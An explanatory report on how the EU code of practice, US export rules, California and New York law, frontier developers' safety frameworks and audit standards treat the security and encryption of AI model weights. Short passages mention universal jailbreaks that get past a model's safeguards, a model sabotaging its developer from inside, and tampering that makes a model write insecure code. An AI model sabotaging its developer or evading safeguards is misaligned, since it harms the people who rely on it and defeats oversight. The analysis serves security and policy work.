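Alder runs its older model on its own servers. Because the model is worse than one anyone can download, Commitment 6 does not apply, and Alder could store the weights unencrypted without breaking the code. It still has to assess the model's risks, keep its safety measures working and report serious incidents. If the better open model disappeared from public download sites, Alder could lose the exemption, and the code gives it no grace period to restore its defences. Continuing to encrypt the files would therefore be an easy precaution.

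Alder's newer model is also hosted and is better than every open model, so all of Commitment 6 applies. Alder lists each server and backup that holds a copy, encrypts the stored files, and decrypts them only into memory. It keeps its keys in a hardware security module instead of TPMs and justifies that choice in its Model Report. The code fits this case best, but Alder's model would become exempt if another company published the weights of a better one.

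Alder then installs the newer model on a server at a hospital. Delivery to a customer does not end Alder's duty under Commitment 6, because the public still cannot download the weights. Alder has to add the hospital's server to its registry and encrypt the weights both in transit and on the server's disk.

Other measures are harder to carry out. The hospital's administrators may be able to copy the files, and Alder cannot control who enters the server room. The code calls for background checks on employees and contractors who might get access to the weights, but the hospital's staff do not work for Alder. Alder could supply a locked server with a TPM and a TEE, keep the administrator account for itself, and release the key only after attestation. If the hospital insists on running the server, Alder has to find another way to meet each objective and justify it in the Model Report. The hospital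 has not signed the code, so its obligations have to be in a contract.

The code suggests that its drafters expected weights to be moved. Providers must give some outside evaluators access to their models, and the permitted methods include on-premise access "including transport" and hardware supplied by the provider. But the code has no separate security measures for these copies, so Alder would have to adapt the general list for an evaluator's office, as it does for the hospital.

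Finally, Alder publishes the newer model. It must protect those weights until the download becomes available, even if it has already announced its plans. After that, the code's security measures no longer apply to the hospital's copy either, though the contract may still restrict what the hospital can do with it.

Alder must still follow the rest of the code if it publishes the weights. Before releasing the model, it must conclude that the risks are acceptable, taking into account that people can retrain an open model to remove its refusals. It must also meet the documentation duties, because the code excuses open-source models from the transparency measures unless they have systemic risk, as Alder's does. The rule is reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial web edition by one of the code's vice-chairs.

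Alder might also have an unpublished version of the same model that it never trained to refuse dangerous requests. Under the glossary, comparisons for Commitment 6 are between single versions of models. The unrestricted version is at least as capable as the published one, so it is not "inferior" and is not exempt. Publishing one version also should not end the protection of another, although under the glossary that depends on context.

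### Where the wording is loose

Appendix 4.2 protects "unreleased" weights, but the glossary does not define the word. It could mean weights that the public cannot download, or weights of a model that is not yet on sale. Under the second reading, Alder could stop encrypting its hosted model on launch day, and the hospital's copy would also fall outside the appendix. That reading would conflict with Commitment 6, which keeps the security measures in place until public download or deletion. The code also requires readers to interpret it in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk. The first reading is therefore much stronger, though without a definition it is not certain.

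The word "inferior" is a bigger problem because models have many abilities. Suppose Alder's model scores 80 on a biology test, 50 on hacking and 55 on mathematics, while the best open model scores 60, 70 and 80 on the same tests. Alder's average is about 62 and the open model's is 70. If models are compared by their average, Alder's model is exempt even though it is much better at biology, which might be the ability that makes losing its weights dangerous.

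A safer test would require one open model to be better at everything relevant to systemic risk. The code uses a similar test elsewhere. A provider may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than another, and so skip some of the risk assessment, only if it shows that the model scores no higher on any relevant benchmark, with a margin for uncertainty, and knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. Commitment 6 has none of these conditions, though its wording, "at least one model", does prevent a provider from combining an open model that is better at biology with another that is better at hacking.

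The wording also does not require that the developer be the one who makes the weights public. If a thief posted Alder's newer model online, the weights would be "publicly available for download", and Alder's duty to protect them would end. Every signatory with a weaker model could also claim the exemption. This looks perverse, since one purpose of Commitment 6 is to reduce the risk from unauthorised releases.

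Ending the duty can make sense even when the weights were released illegally, because once thousands of people have a working copy, encrypting Alder's own files no longer keeps the model out of anyone's hands. But if the file was online for an hour and only a few people downloaded it, Alder's remaining copies would still be worth protecting, because most attackers would have no other source. A sensible regulator would ask whether the weights are still easy to obtain, and would not accept that a brief leak had ended the duty for good.

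### Should weaker models be exempt?

The argument for the exemption is that an attacker gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free. Strict security costs money and slows down research, and the code is supposed to keep its demands in proportion to the risk. A small company with an ageing model could spend the money on something more useful. The exemption also adjusts as open models improve, without anyone having to revise a threshold.

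One argument against it is that a generally weaker model may have a rare and dangerous skill, as in the biology example. Another is that the open model may have safeguards that the stolen one lacks. For instance, the open model's developer might have removed dangerous material from the training data, which is harder to undo than a trained refusal. A provider could address both problems by testing the abilities that matter and trying to bring out each model's full capability, instead of relying on general scores.

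Another objection, which better testing does not answer, is that the argument about free alternatives concerns secrecy, while Commitment 6 also protects models against tampering. Suppose that a million people use Alder's older model and an insider secretly alters its weights so that it writes insecure software. The existence of a better open model would not protect those users. The exemption would be easier to defend if it removed the duty to keep weaker models secret but kept the protection against sabotage.

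The exemption makes sense as a rule about theft even if the best open models are already dangerous, because securing weaker models would not reduce that danger much.

### The US rule on exporting weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, published its rule on 15 January 2025. Most of the rule dealt with advanced chips, but it also created a new category of controlled technology, 4E091, for the weights of advanced AI models. The bureau reasoned that model architectures and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, whereas stolen weights can be copied and sent anywhere instantly.

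The category covered models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes high-impact capabilities. For a simple model in which every parameter is used for every piece of training data, the rule gives this estimate:

operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of pieces of training data

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to adjust the model. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Later training, such as fine-tuning, also counted. If artificial data from another model played a large enough part in the training, the developer sometimes had to add the operations used to make that data, and even those used to train the other model.

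An exporter needed a licence to send such weights to any country. If the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent company was outside a list of 19 places, including the US, officials would refuse the licence by default. Companies from the listed places could receive weights without an individual licence under certain security conditions. The rule placed no new restrictions on use over a network, so a foreign customer could send questions to a model on American servers without receiving its weights.

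The category excluded published weights. It also excluded models built from them, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 25 percent of the operations needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. If matching that model took 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a company could train an open model for up to 10<sup>26</sup> more operations and keep the result secret without bringing it under the control.

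The US exclusion for weaker models worked differently from the EU's. The bureau would estimate how much computing the best published training methods require to match the most advanced published model on a combination of widely used benchmarks. The control did not apply to any model trained with less. The threshold could rise as published models improved, but better training methods would not lower it. An exporter could classify its own model using official guidance or ask the bureau to decide.

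The US test is easier to apply because a company knows how much computing it used, but the test can miss a strong model. Suppose that matching the best open model takes 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations with published methods, and a company with better secret methods uses only 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> to train a model that beats it. The EU code would cover that model, but the US rule would not have.

Oddly, an American developer could have posted an advanced model's weights for the whole world without a licence, but would have needed one, with refusal as the default, to send the same weights to a single hospital company in Brazil. The bureau said that exempting published weights was consistent with its general practice, and that it wanted to control only the most serious risks at the frontier. In effect, the rule relied on developers' commercial reasons for keeping their best models secret.

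### Security conditions for weights held abroad

The conditions for storing controlled weights abroad were much more detailed than Appendix 4.2. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, includes the guidelines for approved data centres. Sites had to meet the standard the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified cloud data, and an outside assessor had to certify their compliance every year. Sites also needed a programme against insider threats and had to check anyone allowed in without an escort.

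The weights had to be on dedicated devices that no other organisation used. The operator had to limit the output of every connection that gave direct or indirect access to the weights. A connection fast enough to transfer the whole model out in six months or less could offer only a narrow set of functions, such as answering questions. For a one-terabyte model, this restriction applied to any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes a second.

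The export rule's conditions specifically for weights do not mention encryption, but they would have required operators holding the weights to follow all the best practices in the NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, including its advice on encrypted storage and hardware security modules.

These conditions would have made delivery to an ordinary customer very difficult, even in a friendly country. The licence exception as printed allows weights to go to a German hospital company only if the company stores them somewhere that meets the conditions on baseline security, AI security and staff. Few hospital server rooms would meet them, so the company would probably have had to rent space in an approved data centre or use the model over a network.

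The data-centre guidelines end with an exemption for "intentional publication" of weights, data or code. A thief's posting is not an intentional publication by the developer, so this wording avoids some of the trouble that the EU's wording causes. However, the word "intentional" appears only in these guidelines, and the exclusion for published weights in category 4E091 depends on the general definition of "published" in US export law.

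### Withdrawn but still in print

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, companies had 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year to meet the main security conditions. On 13 May 2025, two days before the first deadline, the new administration said in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. It told officials not to enforce the rule and promised to repeal it formally by regulation and then replace it.

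A press release does not change a regulation, and a note from the law firm Baker McKenzie, *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*, pointed out that the export regulations remained as they were until the bureau published a formal notice. More than a year later, on 7 August 2026, *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still listed weights under 4E091, along with the security conditions for storing them.

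Officials are therefore unlikely to demand a licence under the 2025 rule from a developer that sends weights abroad, although other export controls, such as those on sanctioned buyers, may still apply. But an instruction not to enforce a rule is easier to reverse than a repeal, so while the rule remains in force, a cautious exporter has reason to record how much computing its model took and which published model it was compared with.

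## What frontier developers promise, and California's duty to disclose it

While the European code lists the security measures developers are expected to take, California's law on frontier models requires each large developer to publish its own and penalises it for not following them. How well the California law protects weights therefore depends on what developers choose to promise, and they promise very little about encryption.

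### What SB 53 requires

California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, puts its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it handles ten subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders.

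The Act doesn't mention encryption or keys, and it sets no minimum level of security. A framework that never mentions encryption could comply, as long as it describes some practices and the company follows them.

Under California's law, a company that breaks its own framework can owe up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. That amount is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company the law covers, whereas the EU can fine a company 3 percent.

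Suppose Alder, the developer in the earlier examples, is large enough to be covered by SB 53 and keeps an unreleased model on an old test cluster whose storage cannot encrypt. If Alder promised in its framework to encrypt all weights at rest, it is breaking the law. If the framework allows the head of security to approve an alternative in writing, and she has done so, Alder is complying. It is also complying if it promised only "appropriate safeguards" and the cluster has some. SB 53 therefore gives companies equally good reasons to write an exception process into their frameworks and to keep their promises vague.

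Alder can also weaken its promise later. It has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change.

### Which weights are "unreleased"?

SB 53 has the same problem as the European code. It protects "unreleased" weights but doesn't define the word. The natural reading is that weights are unreleased until the developer lets the public download them. But the Act requires a developer to publish the "release date" of each model it deploys, including hosted models, whose weights never leave the company. Someone could therefore argue that a model's weights are released on the day the model goes on sale.

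The clause probably covers models that are already on sale, as long as their weights haven't been released. It refers to unreleased weights, not to the weights of unreleased models. Excluding models on sale would also be strange, because the models most worth stealing are usually on sale.

When Alder delivers a model by installing it at a hospital, it has "deployed" the model under the Act, which defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. It is unclear whether Alder has also released the weights. A careful developer would treat them as unreleased and describe in its framework how it protects copies at customers' sites.

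The Act has one outright exemption that could affect deliveries to government. The Act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a secrecy clause in a defence contract might override the duty to publish, though only to the extent of the conflict.

### A theft that nobody has to report

Under SB 53, stealing a frontier model's weights, or accessing them without authorisation, is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer then has 15 days to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger. If a criminal group copies Alder's weights and hurts nobody, Alder does not have to report the theft under this clause. The European code would give Alder five days to report the theft after reasonably suspecting it.

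The injury test seems misplaced because officials can do most to limit the damage before a thief has used or published the model, when there is no injury to report. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a proposal for a federal law that would count any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as an incident, whether or not it causes injury.

### What New York adds

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced much of the original text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

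The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's clause on unreleased weights almost word for word and does not require encryption either. But developers must describe their practices "in detail", so a promise of appropriate safeguards without specifics would be harder to defend. Developers must also report an incident within 72 hours, though a theft of weights that causes no injury still does not count as one. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

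New York also creates an office to run the law, with power to make rules, including further reporting requirements. The office could, for example, ask developers how many copies of their weights are unencrypted and who approved each one.

The original version went further by requiring companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections, which the advocacy group ARI praised in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (November 2025). A court could have asked whether leaving weights unencrypted was reasonable, but under the amended version the main question is whether the company did what it had published.

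### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic has published more about its plans for protecting weights than the law requires. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of voluntary commitments that the company has revised many times. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version in force when Anthropic first activated its stricter protections, groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The third level, ASL-3, applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) names Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, as the first model deployed under ASL-3.

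The ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and some employees from stealing weights. It also covers state hacking programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state.

To meet the standard, Anthropic has to map the likely attacks, set up suitable controls and plan audits that include independent testing. It expects to need 5 to 10 percent of its employees in security and related work. Encryption appears once, between "physical security" and "cloud security" in a list of expected controls. The standard does not specify a key length, where Anthropic keeps the keys or who can use them. It commits the company to align "where appropriate" with RAND's 2024 study and the NSA's guidance, which are much more specific.

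Anthropic's other public descriptions of ASL-3 security focus more on controlling access. A non-binding plan from October 2024, still on the company's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), describes 17 kinds of control without mentioning encryption. Nobody would have permanent, high-privilege access to the weights. An employee who needed access would have to give a reason, get a colleague's approval and confirm the request with a hardware device. Anthropic also planned to plant fake model weights as bait for intruders. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reported that when the company activated ASL-3, it was also limiting outbound traffic to prevent theft of a complete set of weights. RAND's SL3 includes similar limits.

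Given these controls, Anthropic almost certainly encrypts its weights. But a reader can't tell from these documents alone which copies it encrypts or whether it makes exceptions.

### The insiders left out

On 14 May 2025, eight days before announcing the activation, Anthropic narrowed the standard. The previous version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excludes all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, even those acting alone.

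A "sophisticated" insider is anyone who has permanent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Any other insider is "basic". The word "sophisticated" is misleading because it refers to access, not skill, so a brilliant hacker in the sales department who has no such access is a basic insider.

Encryption helps protect model weights from a hacker who works in sales but does little to stop an engineer, so the standard leaves out most of the people encryption is least able to stop.

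Anthropic gives its reasons in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The weapons threat that ASL-3 addresses involves many people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thinks this is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than from theft, and that the few employees capable of stealing the model barely change the risk. ASL-3 security also applies to models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher, but the main worry there is that a model could sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal it.

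The reply about junior researchers is reasonable. The argument about weapons is weaker, because a single engineer could post the weights online, where many people could download them and remove the model's safeguards. The small number of engineers who could do this makes a leak less likely, but it does not limit the harm from one. Anthropic can also fix a jailbreak after discovering it, but it could not recall leaked weights.

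Despite the exclusion, several controls in Anthropic's 2024 plan, such as temporary access and a colleague's approval, are aimed at these employees. But the company no longer promises that those controls will be good enough. ASL-3 is therefore not the same as RAND's SL3, despite the similar name, since SL3 covers insiders and includes strict limits on people who work directly with weights.

### Models on a partner's machines

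Version 2.2 requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet the ASL-3 standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment" with different safeguards. This is one of the few developer commitments that directly address delivery.

Anthropic's policy applies the same standard wherever the model runs, so partners are not exempt. If a partner's servers lack a control that Anthropic uses on its own systems, Anthropic has to explain how the model still meets the standard. That explanation would look much like a list of exceptions and compensating controls, but the policy does not require Anthropic to publish it or show it to the partner's customers.

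The most important partners are probably cloud companies, which run Anthropic's models in their own data centres and in some cases develop competing models. ASL-3 requires Anthropic to defend against corporate espionage teams but not sophisticated insiders, and the policy does not make clear which group would include a cloud company's engineer who copied the weights for her employer. It lists "internal employees" as a separate group, which suggests that she is a corporate spy and that Anthropic has to defend against her. But the footnote defines insiders by their access to systems that process weights, which she may have. If she counts as an insider, a partner with broad access to the machines could fall outside the standard that Anthropic is supposed to be documenting.

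### Who could approve a departure

Under version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees it, could approve interim measures if the company could not put the ASL-3 measures in place immediately. The interim measures had to be faster or simpler but give "the same level of assurance". The two executives also had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees appoint some of the directors.

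The policy's example of an interim security measure is storing the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. Isolating an old cluster that cannot encrypt might therefore qualify. Anthropic promised to delete the weights if no interim measure was good enough.

This comes close to a proper exception process, since senior people must approve a compensating control and tell others about it. It lacks a fixed expiry date, though the measures were meant to last only until the full standard was in place.

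### What the 2026 versions kept and dropped

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has amended it several times since. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, treats weights quite differently from version 2.2.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Security for current models | Meet listed ASL-3 criteria | "Maintain or improve on" existing ASL-3 protections |
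| Security against leading states | Required for models that dramatically speed up AI research | Recommended for the whole industry, not promised by Anthropic alone |
| Encryption | Mentioned once | Not mentioned |
| Partners' environments | Document how models meet the standard | No separate duty, but an officer reviews major contracts |
| Departures | Two executives approve equivalent measures in advance | Public reports disclose noteworthy deviations afterwards |

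Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, includes them among the safeguards that the company commits to regardless of what its competitors do. But version 3.4 of the policy describes the security protections only as "a number of noteworthy security controls", and the details may change as long as the protection does not get weaker.

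For stronger models, Anthropic now recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 but does not promise to reach it alone. It plans to fund ambitious security research and keep detailed logs of its AI development, which it will search for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. The company argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. But it does promise to delay its own work in some circumstances, for example if it clearly has a large lead. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi objected that the rewritten policy broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

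Little was lost on encryption, because version 2.2 contained so little about it. The changes concerning partners and departures matter more. An executive who has to approve a departure in advance can stop it, which someone reading about it in a report months later cannot do. The new system does have one advantage, since the public may now learn of the departure. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and they must cover noteworthy deviations from the practices described in the previous report, including temporary ones.

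California enforces Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 rather than its Responsible Scaling Policy, which as of Version 3.4 leaves legal requirements to separate documents. Anthropic published the framework on 19 December 2025 and says it covers how the company protects weights. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) called Anthropic the first major AI company to detail plans for complying with the law. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, the penalty for breaking one's own framework probably would not apply. The Attorney General might still have a case if the company had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

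### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 uses RAND's scale directly. It recommends security at around SL2 for models that could give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that can automate it. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind argues that such measures protect society only if other developers adopt them too.

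OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires stronger security controls once a model reaches its "High" level of dangerous capability. An internal safety group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership decides. OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly discloses that it has done so.

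Meta has published the weights of many of its models, so it first decides whether to keep a model secret. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta does not release a model that would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, and only a core research team has access to it. If the model would uniquely enable such an attack, Meta stops development, restricts access further, and protects the model against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition is a broad exception, because it lets Meta limit security on grounds of cost for the models it considers most dangerous.

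SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, so any of these three may since have changed.

### What an outsider can check

An outsider can compare successive versions of a framework and see when a promise has been removed. Checking whether a company keeps its promises is much harder, because the company holds the evidence and redacts much of what it writes about security.

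Anthropic redacted parts of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), a public list of its safety goals, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current defences. SB 53 allows redactions for the same reason, but the developer must describe and justify them as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

This is a good reason to withhold some details, such as the sites where weights are unencrypted and the rules that trigger an alarm, which would be very useful to a thief. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the basic facts about encryption. AES is designed to be secure even when the attacker knows exactly how it works, and a thief gains almost nothing from learning that a company uses 256-bit keys and stores them in hardware security modules. A company could also publish how many exceptions it has approved, and how long they last, without revealing where they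 are.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026, the first in the series, has a section on notable security controls. Outside reviewers could see more than the public, since version 3.4 of the company's policy allows them to receive nearly unredacted reports. But a full external review is required only if a report covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions hide something important. The trustees can request one at other times. The company also commissions a review of whether it followed its procedures about once a year, but this doesn't assess whether the weights are safe.

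An earlier draft of the Act would have required developers to undergo annual third-party audits from 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. The final Act has no such requirement, but its author, Senator Scott Wiener, predicted in Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) that audits could return under the next governor.

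In September 2026 the governor signed two laws that create a framework for independent AI audits and a state register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But a promise of "noteworthy security controls" gives an auditor little that is definite to check. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), treats the level of detail in developers' frameworks as one of the choices California still has to make. The state may also go beyond disclosure. On 18 November it recommended legislation with safety and security standards, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

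The most recent outside estimate of actual security, in the December 2026 report, put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. That roughly matches Anthropic's goal for ASL-3 and is about one level below what Anthropic now recommends for the most dangerous models. A rating for a whole company also reveals little about a particular copy of its weights, such as one on a partner's server. A customer who wants to know whether that copy is encrypted, and who can decrypt it, will have to ask for that information in the contract.

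## How auditors treat an exception: the HITRUST requirement and similar controls

Most organisations that hold model weights are not frontier developers, so neither California's law nor the security part of the European code applies to them. A hospital group or a software company is more likely to encounter an encryption rule in an audit, when an assessor asks to see its policies and storage settings.

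### What HITRUST requires

HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies the security of companies' computer systems, has a requirement for encrypting AI material at rest. It covers the data used to train, test, validate and fine-tune models, the models themselves, and any embeddings (lists of numbers that represent documents so a system can search them by meaning). The organisation being assessed must also follow its own policies on encryption strength and key management. The assessor therefore has six items to check.

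The requirement sets no key length or storage location for the keys. A company whose policy allows 128-bit keys satisfies the item on strength by using them. Other parts of the audit may be stricter, because HITRUST offers its AI certification only as an add-on to one of its general security assessments.

HITRUST adds the encryption requirement if the company answers yes to either of two questions. One is whether confidential or regulated data went into training or tuning the model, or into the documents the model looks up when answering. The other is whether the model's architecture and parameters are confidential to the company.

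The requirement does not explicitly exclude public models. A company that runs a downloaded open-weight model without confidential data answers no to both questions, so the requirement does not apply. If the company lets the same model look up patient records, the first answer becomes yes and all six items apply, including the one on encrypting models. Read literally, the requirement then makes the company encrypt a file that anyone can download. The same happens if the company runs one secret model alongside several public ones, because HITRUST tells companies with a mix of models to answer for the most confidential one. The result is clumsy but does little harm, since ordinary disk encryption covers every file on the disk.

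A more serious problem arises when a company spends heavily on fine-tuning an open model with public data and keeps the new weights secret, because the model's parameters are then confidential but its architecture is not. HITRUST's question joins the two with "and", and the note attached to the requirement mentions only the architecture, so the company could answer no and leave valuable weights unencrypted. Yes is the better answer, because HITRUST says the question is meant to prevent theft of the model.

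### What the assessor looks at

HITRUST lists five kinds of evidence for each item. The assessor looks for a policy, then for a procedure that explains how staff carry it out. To test whether the company has carried out the policy, the assessor reviews configurations, using a sample where possible. For a model, that could mean checking several storage locations to confirm that encryption is on and that the keys comply with the company's policy. The assessor then looks for measurements of how well the control works, and for a process to deal with the problems they reveal. This process is the closest the requirement comes to a procedure for exceptions.

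An application company that uses another company's hosted model can rely on the provider's result for this requirement if the provider has a suitable HITRUST assessment and shares it. This makes sense when the provider stores the only copy of the model, but much less sense for a copy on the customer's own disk, which the provider's assessor never examined.

HITRUST certifies systems in operation and excludes "built but not installed" software, so a developer cannot certify a model as a product and ship the certificate with it. A buyer who sees a HITRUST certificate should ask which installation it covers.

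The AI requirements became available with version 11.4.0 of HITRUST's framework. According to Crowe (2026), an accounting and consulting firm, version 11.8.0 came out on 8 May 2026 and merged more overlapping requirements. HITRUST planned to release version 11.9 later in the year. A company should check the wording in the version its assessor will use.

### Rules that mention exceptions, and rules that don't

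The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, addresses exceptions in its AI Controls Matrix. *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells developers to encrypt exported weights before distributing them and to manage exceptions for "open-source releases or customer-delivered models". Developers must document and review each exception and limit it to approved distribution channels.

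The matrix also has a general exception process. The company must assess the risk of every departure from policy, have it approved at the right level and give it an expiry date. It logs the reason, approvals, expiry date and compensating controls where an auditor can see them.

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* has no such process. It recommends encrypting weights at rest and in transit, using hardware-based encryption for storage, and keeping weights on "secure servers, not local devices". RAND's full table of 19 controls for weights also includes a central inventory of models in production and regular checks that nobody has altered the files. A computer on a factory floor might count as a local device, which would break one of these controls. But if it has no network connection, it meets another control very well, the one for isolating stored weights from external access.

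NIST is writing "overlays" that adapt its SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* names model weights among the components the project covers. (NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after the president ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) By 20 October, NIST had listed only a concept paper and an outline.

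The outline, NIST (2026), covers predictive AI, including models that a company runs on its own premises to predict equipment failures. It lists SC-28, the catalogue's control on protecting stored information, as a candidate but does not yet adapt it. NIST plans a separate volume for AI developers and expects to finish the series in 2027. Until then, auditors can apply SC-28 to weights as they would to any other sensitive file, but they have no finished NIST overlay that covers the delivery of weights.

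### Ways to depart from a control

Tailoring a control means changing it before applying it. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that organisations can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance and fill in the values left blank. A company could tailor its encryption control to exempt published weights.

NIST's SP 800-53B, the companion volume that sets standard selections of controls, treats choosing a compensating control as part of tailoring. Under this guidance, the organisation should explain why it cannot use the original control and how the substitute does the same job.

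Some risk usually remains after treatment, and ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, requires the risk's owner to accept it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) has auditors inspect a sample of these decisions for the reasoning and for evidence that a risk owner or senior manager approved them.

If the organisation intends to fix the problem, it also needs a plan with dates. SP 800-53 calls this a "plan of action and milestones" (control CA-5). The Cloud Security Alliance calls it a "corrective action plan", and its auditors check that someone accountable approved the plan and that the organisation retested the model after the fix.

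Alder's old test cluster cannot encrypt, so it needs a plan of this kind. Alder orders new storage and moves the weights to it, which ends the exception. A customer's site with no network connection may stay offline for twenty years, so Alder needs compensating controls there, and someone has to reassess periodically whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### A worked example: the factory with no network link

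In this hypothetical example, Alder licenses a model to Brandt, a company that makes pumps. The model finds faulty welds in photographs. It has 7 billion parameters stored in 2 bytes each, so its weights fill 14 gigabytes. Brandt's plant has no outside network link.

The plant does not need an exception from encryption, because the server can encrypt its disk and keep the key in its Trusted Platform Module (TPM). However, the server cannot contact Alder's key management system, which under Alder's policy must approve and log every decryption. Alder would therefore meet HITRUST's item on encrypting models but miss the one on key management, so the exception should cover only key management.

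| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version and file hash | Weld inspection model 3.2.1; full SHA-256 hash of the unencrypted weights |
| Recipient and site | Brandt, Plant 2, inspection server with serial number A-1147; one copy, no local backup |
| Control not met | Alder's key management system must approve and log each decryption |
| Reason | The plant's safety rules forbid an outside network link; Brandt cannot use a hosted model |
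| Compensating controls | Encrypted disk with its key in the TPM; signed software only; USB ports disabled; locked cabinet with numbered seals; local log that Alder collects every three months; contract terms against copying |
| Key holder | The server's TPM holds the working key; Alder keeps a recovery key in its hardware security module; Brandt receives neither |
| Remaining risk | A skilled person with long physical access could extract the key or read the weights from memory |
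| Approver | Alder's head of security, after a written risk assessment |
| Start and expiry | 1 February 2027 to 31 January 2028 |
| Events that trigger review | New model version; repair or move of the server; broken seal; missed inspection; new network link; change of Brandt's ownership; known flaw in the TPM |
| Steps on termination | Alder's engineer collects the log, erases the TPM's key, wipes and removes the disk, and updates the inventory; both companies sign a record |

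The hash is a short value computed from the file, and any change to the weights produces a different one. If Alder retrains the model and keeps the same name, the new file will not match the record, and Alder has to consider it separately. Alder hashes the unencrypted weights because encrypting the same file with another key would change the encrypted file's hash. The Cloud Security Alliance asks developers to compare hashes at least once a year and whenever a model changes hands. It also asks them to sign models and to check the signature each time a model changes hands or is loaded from storage.

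The entry for the key holder should state the risk that remains even though Brandt never receives the key. Brandt owns the building, and its staff have access to the server all night. Someone who extracted the weights could copy the 14 gigabytes to a portable drive in a few minutes, and Alder might not see a broken seal for three months. The head of security has to decide whether that risk is acceptable, and for a model that inspects welds it probably is. The same record would be a poor basis for delivering Alder's best general-purpose model, which would need several approvers under RAND's SL3 and a justification to regulators under the European code.

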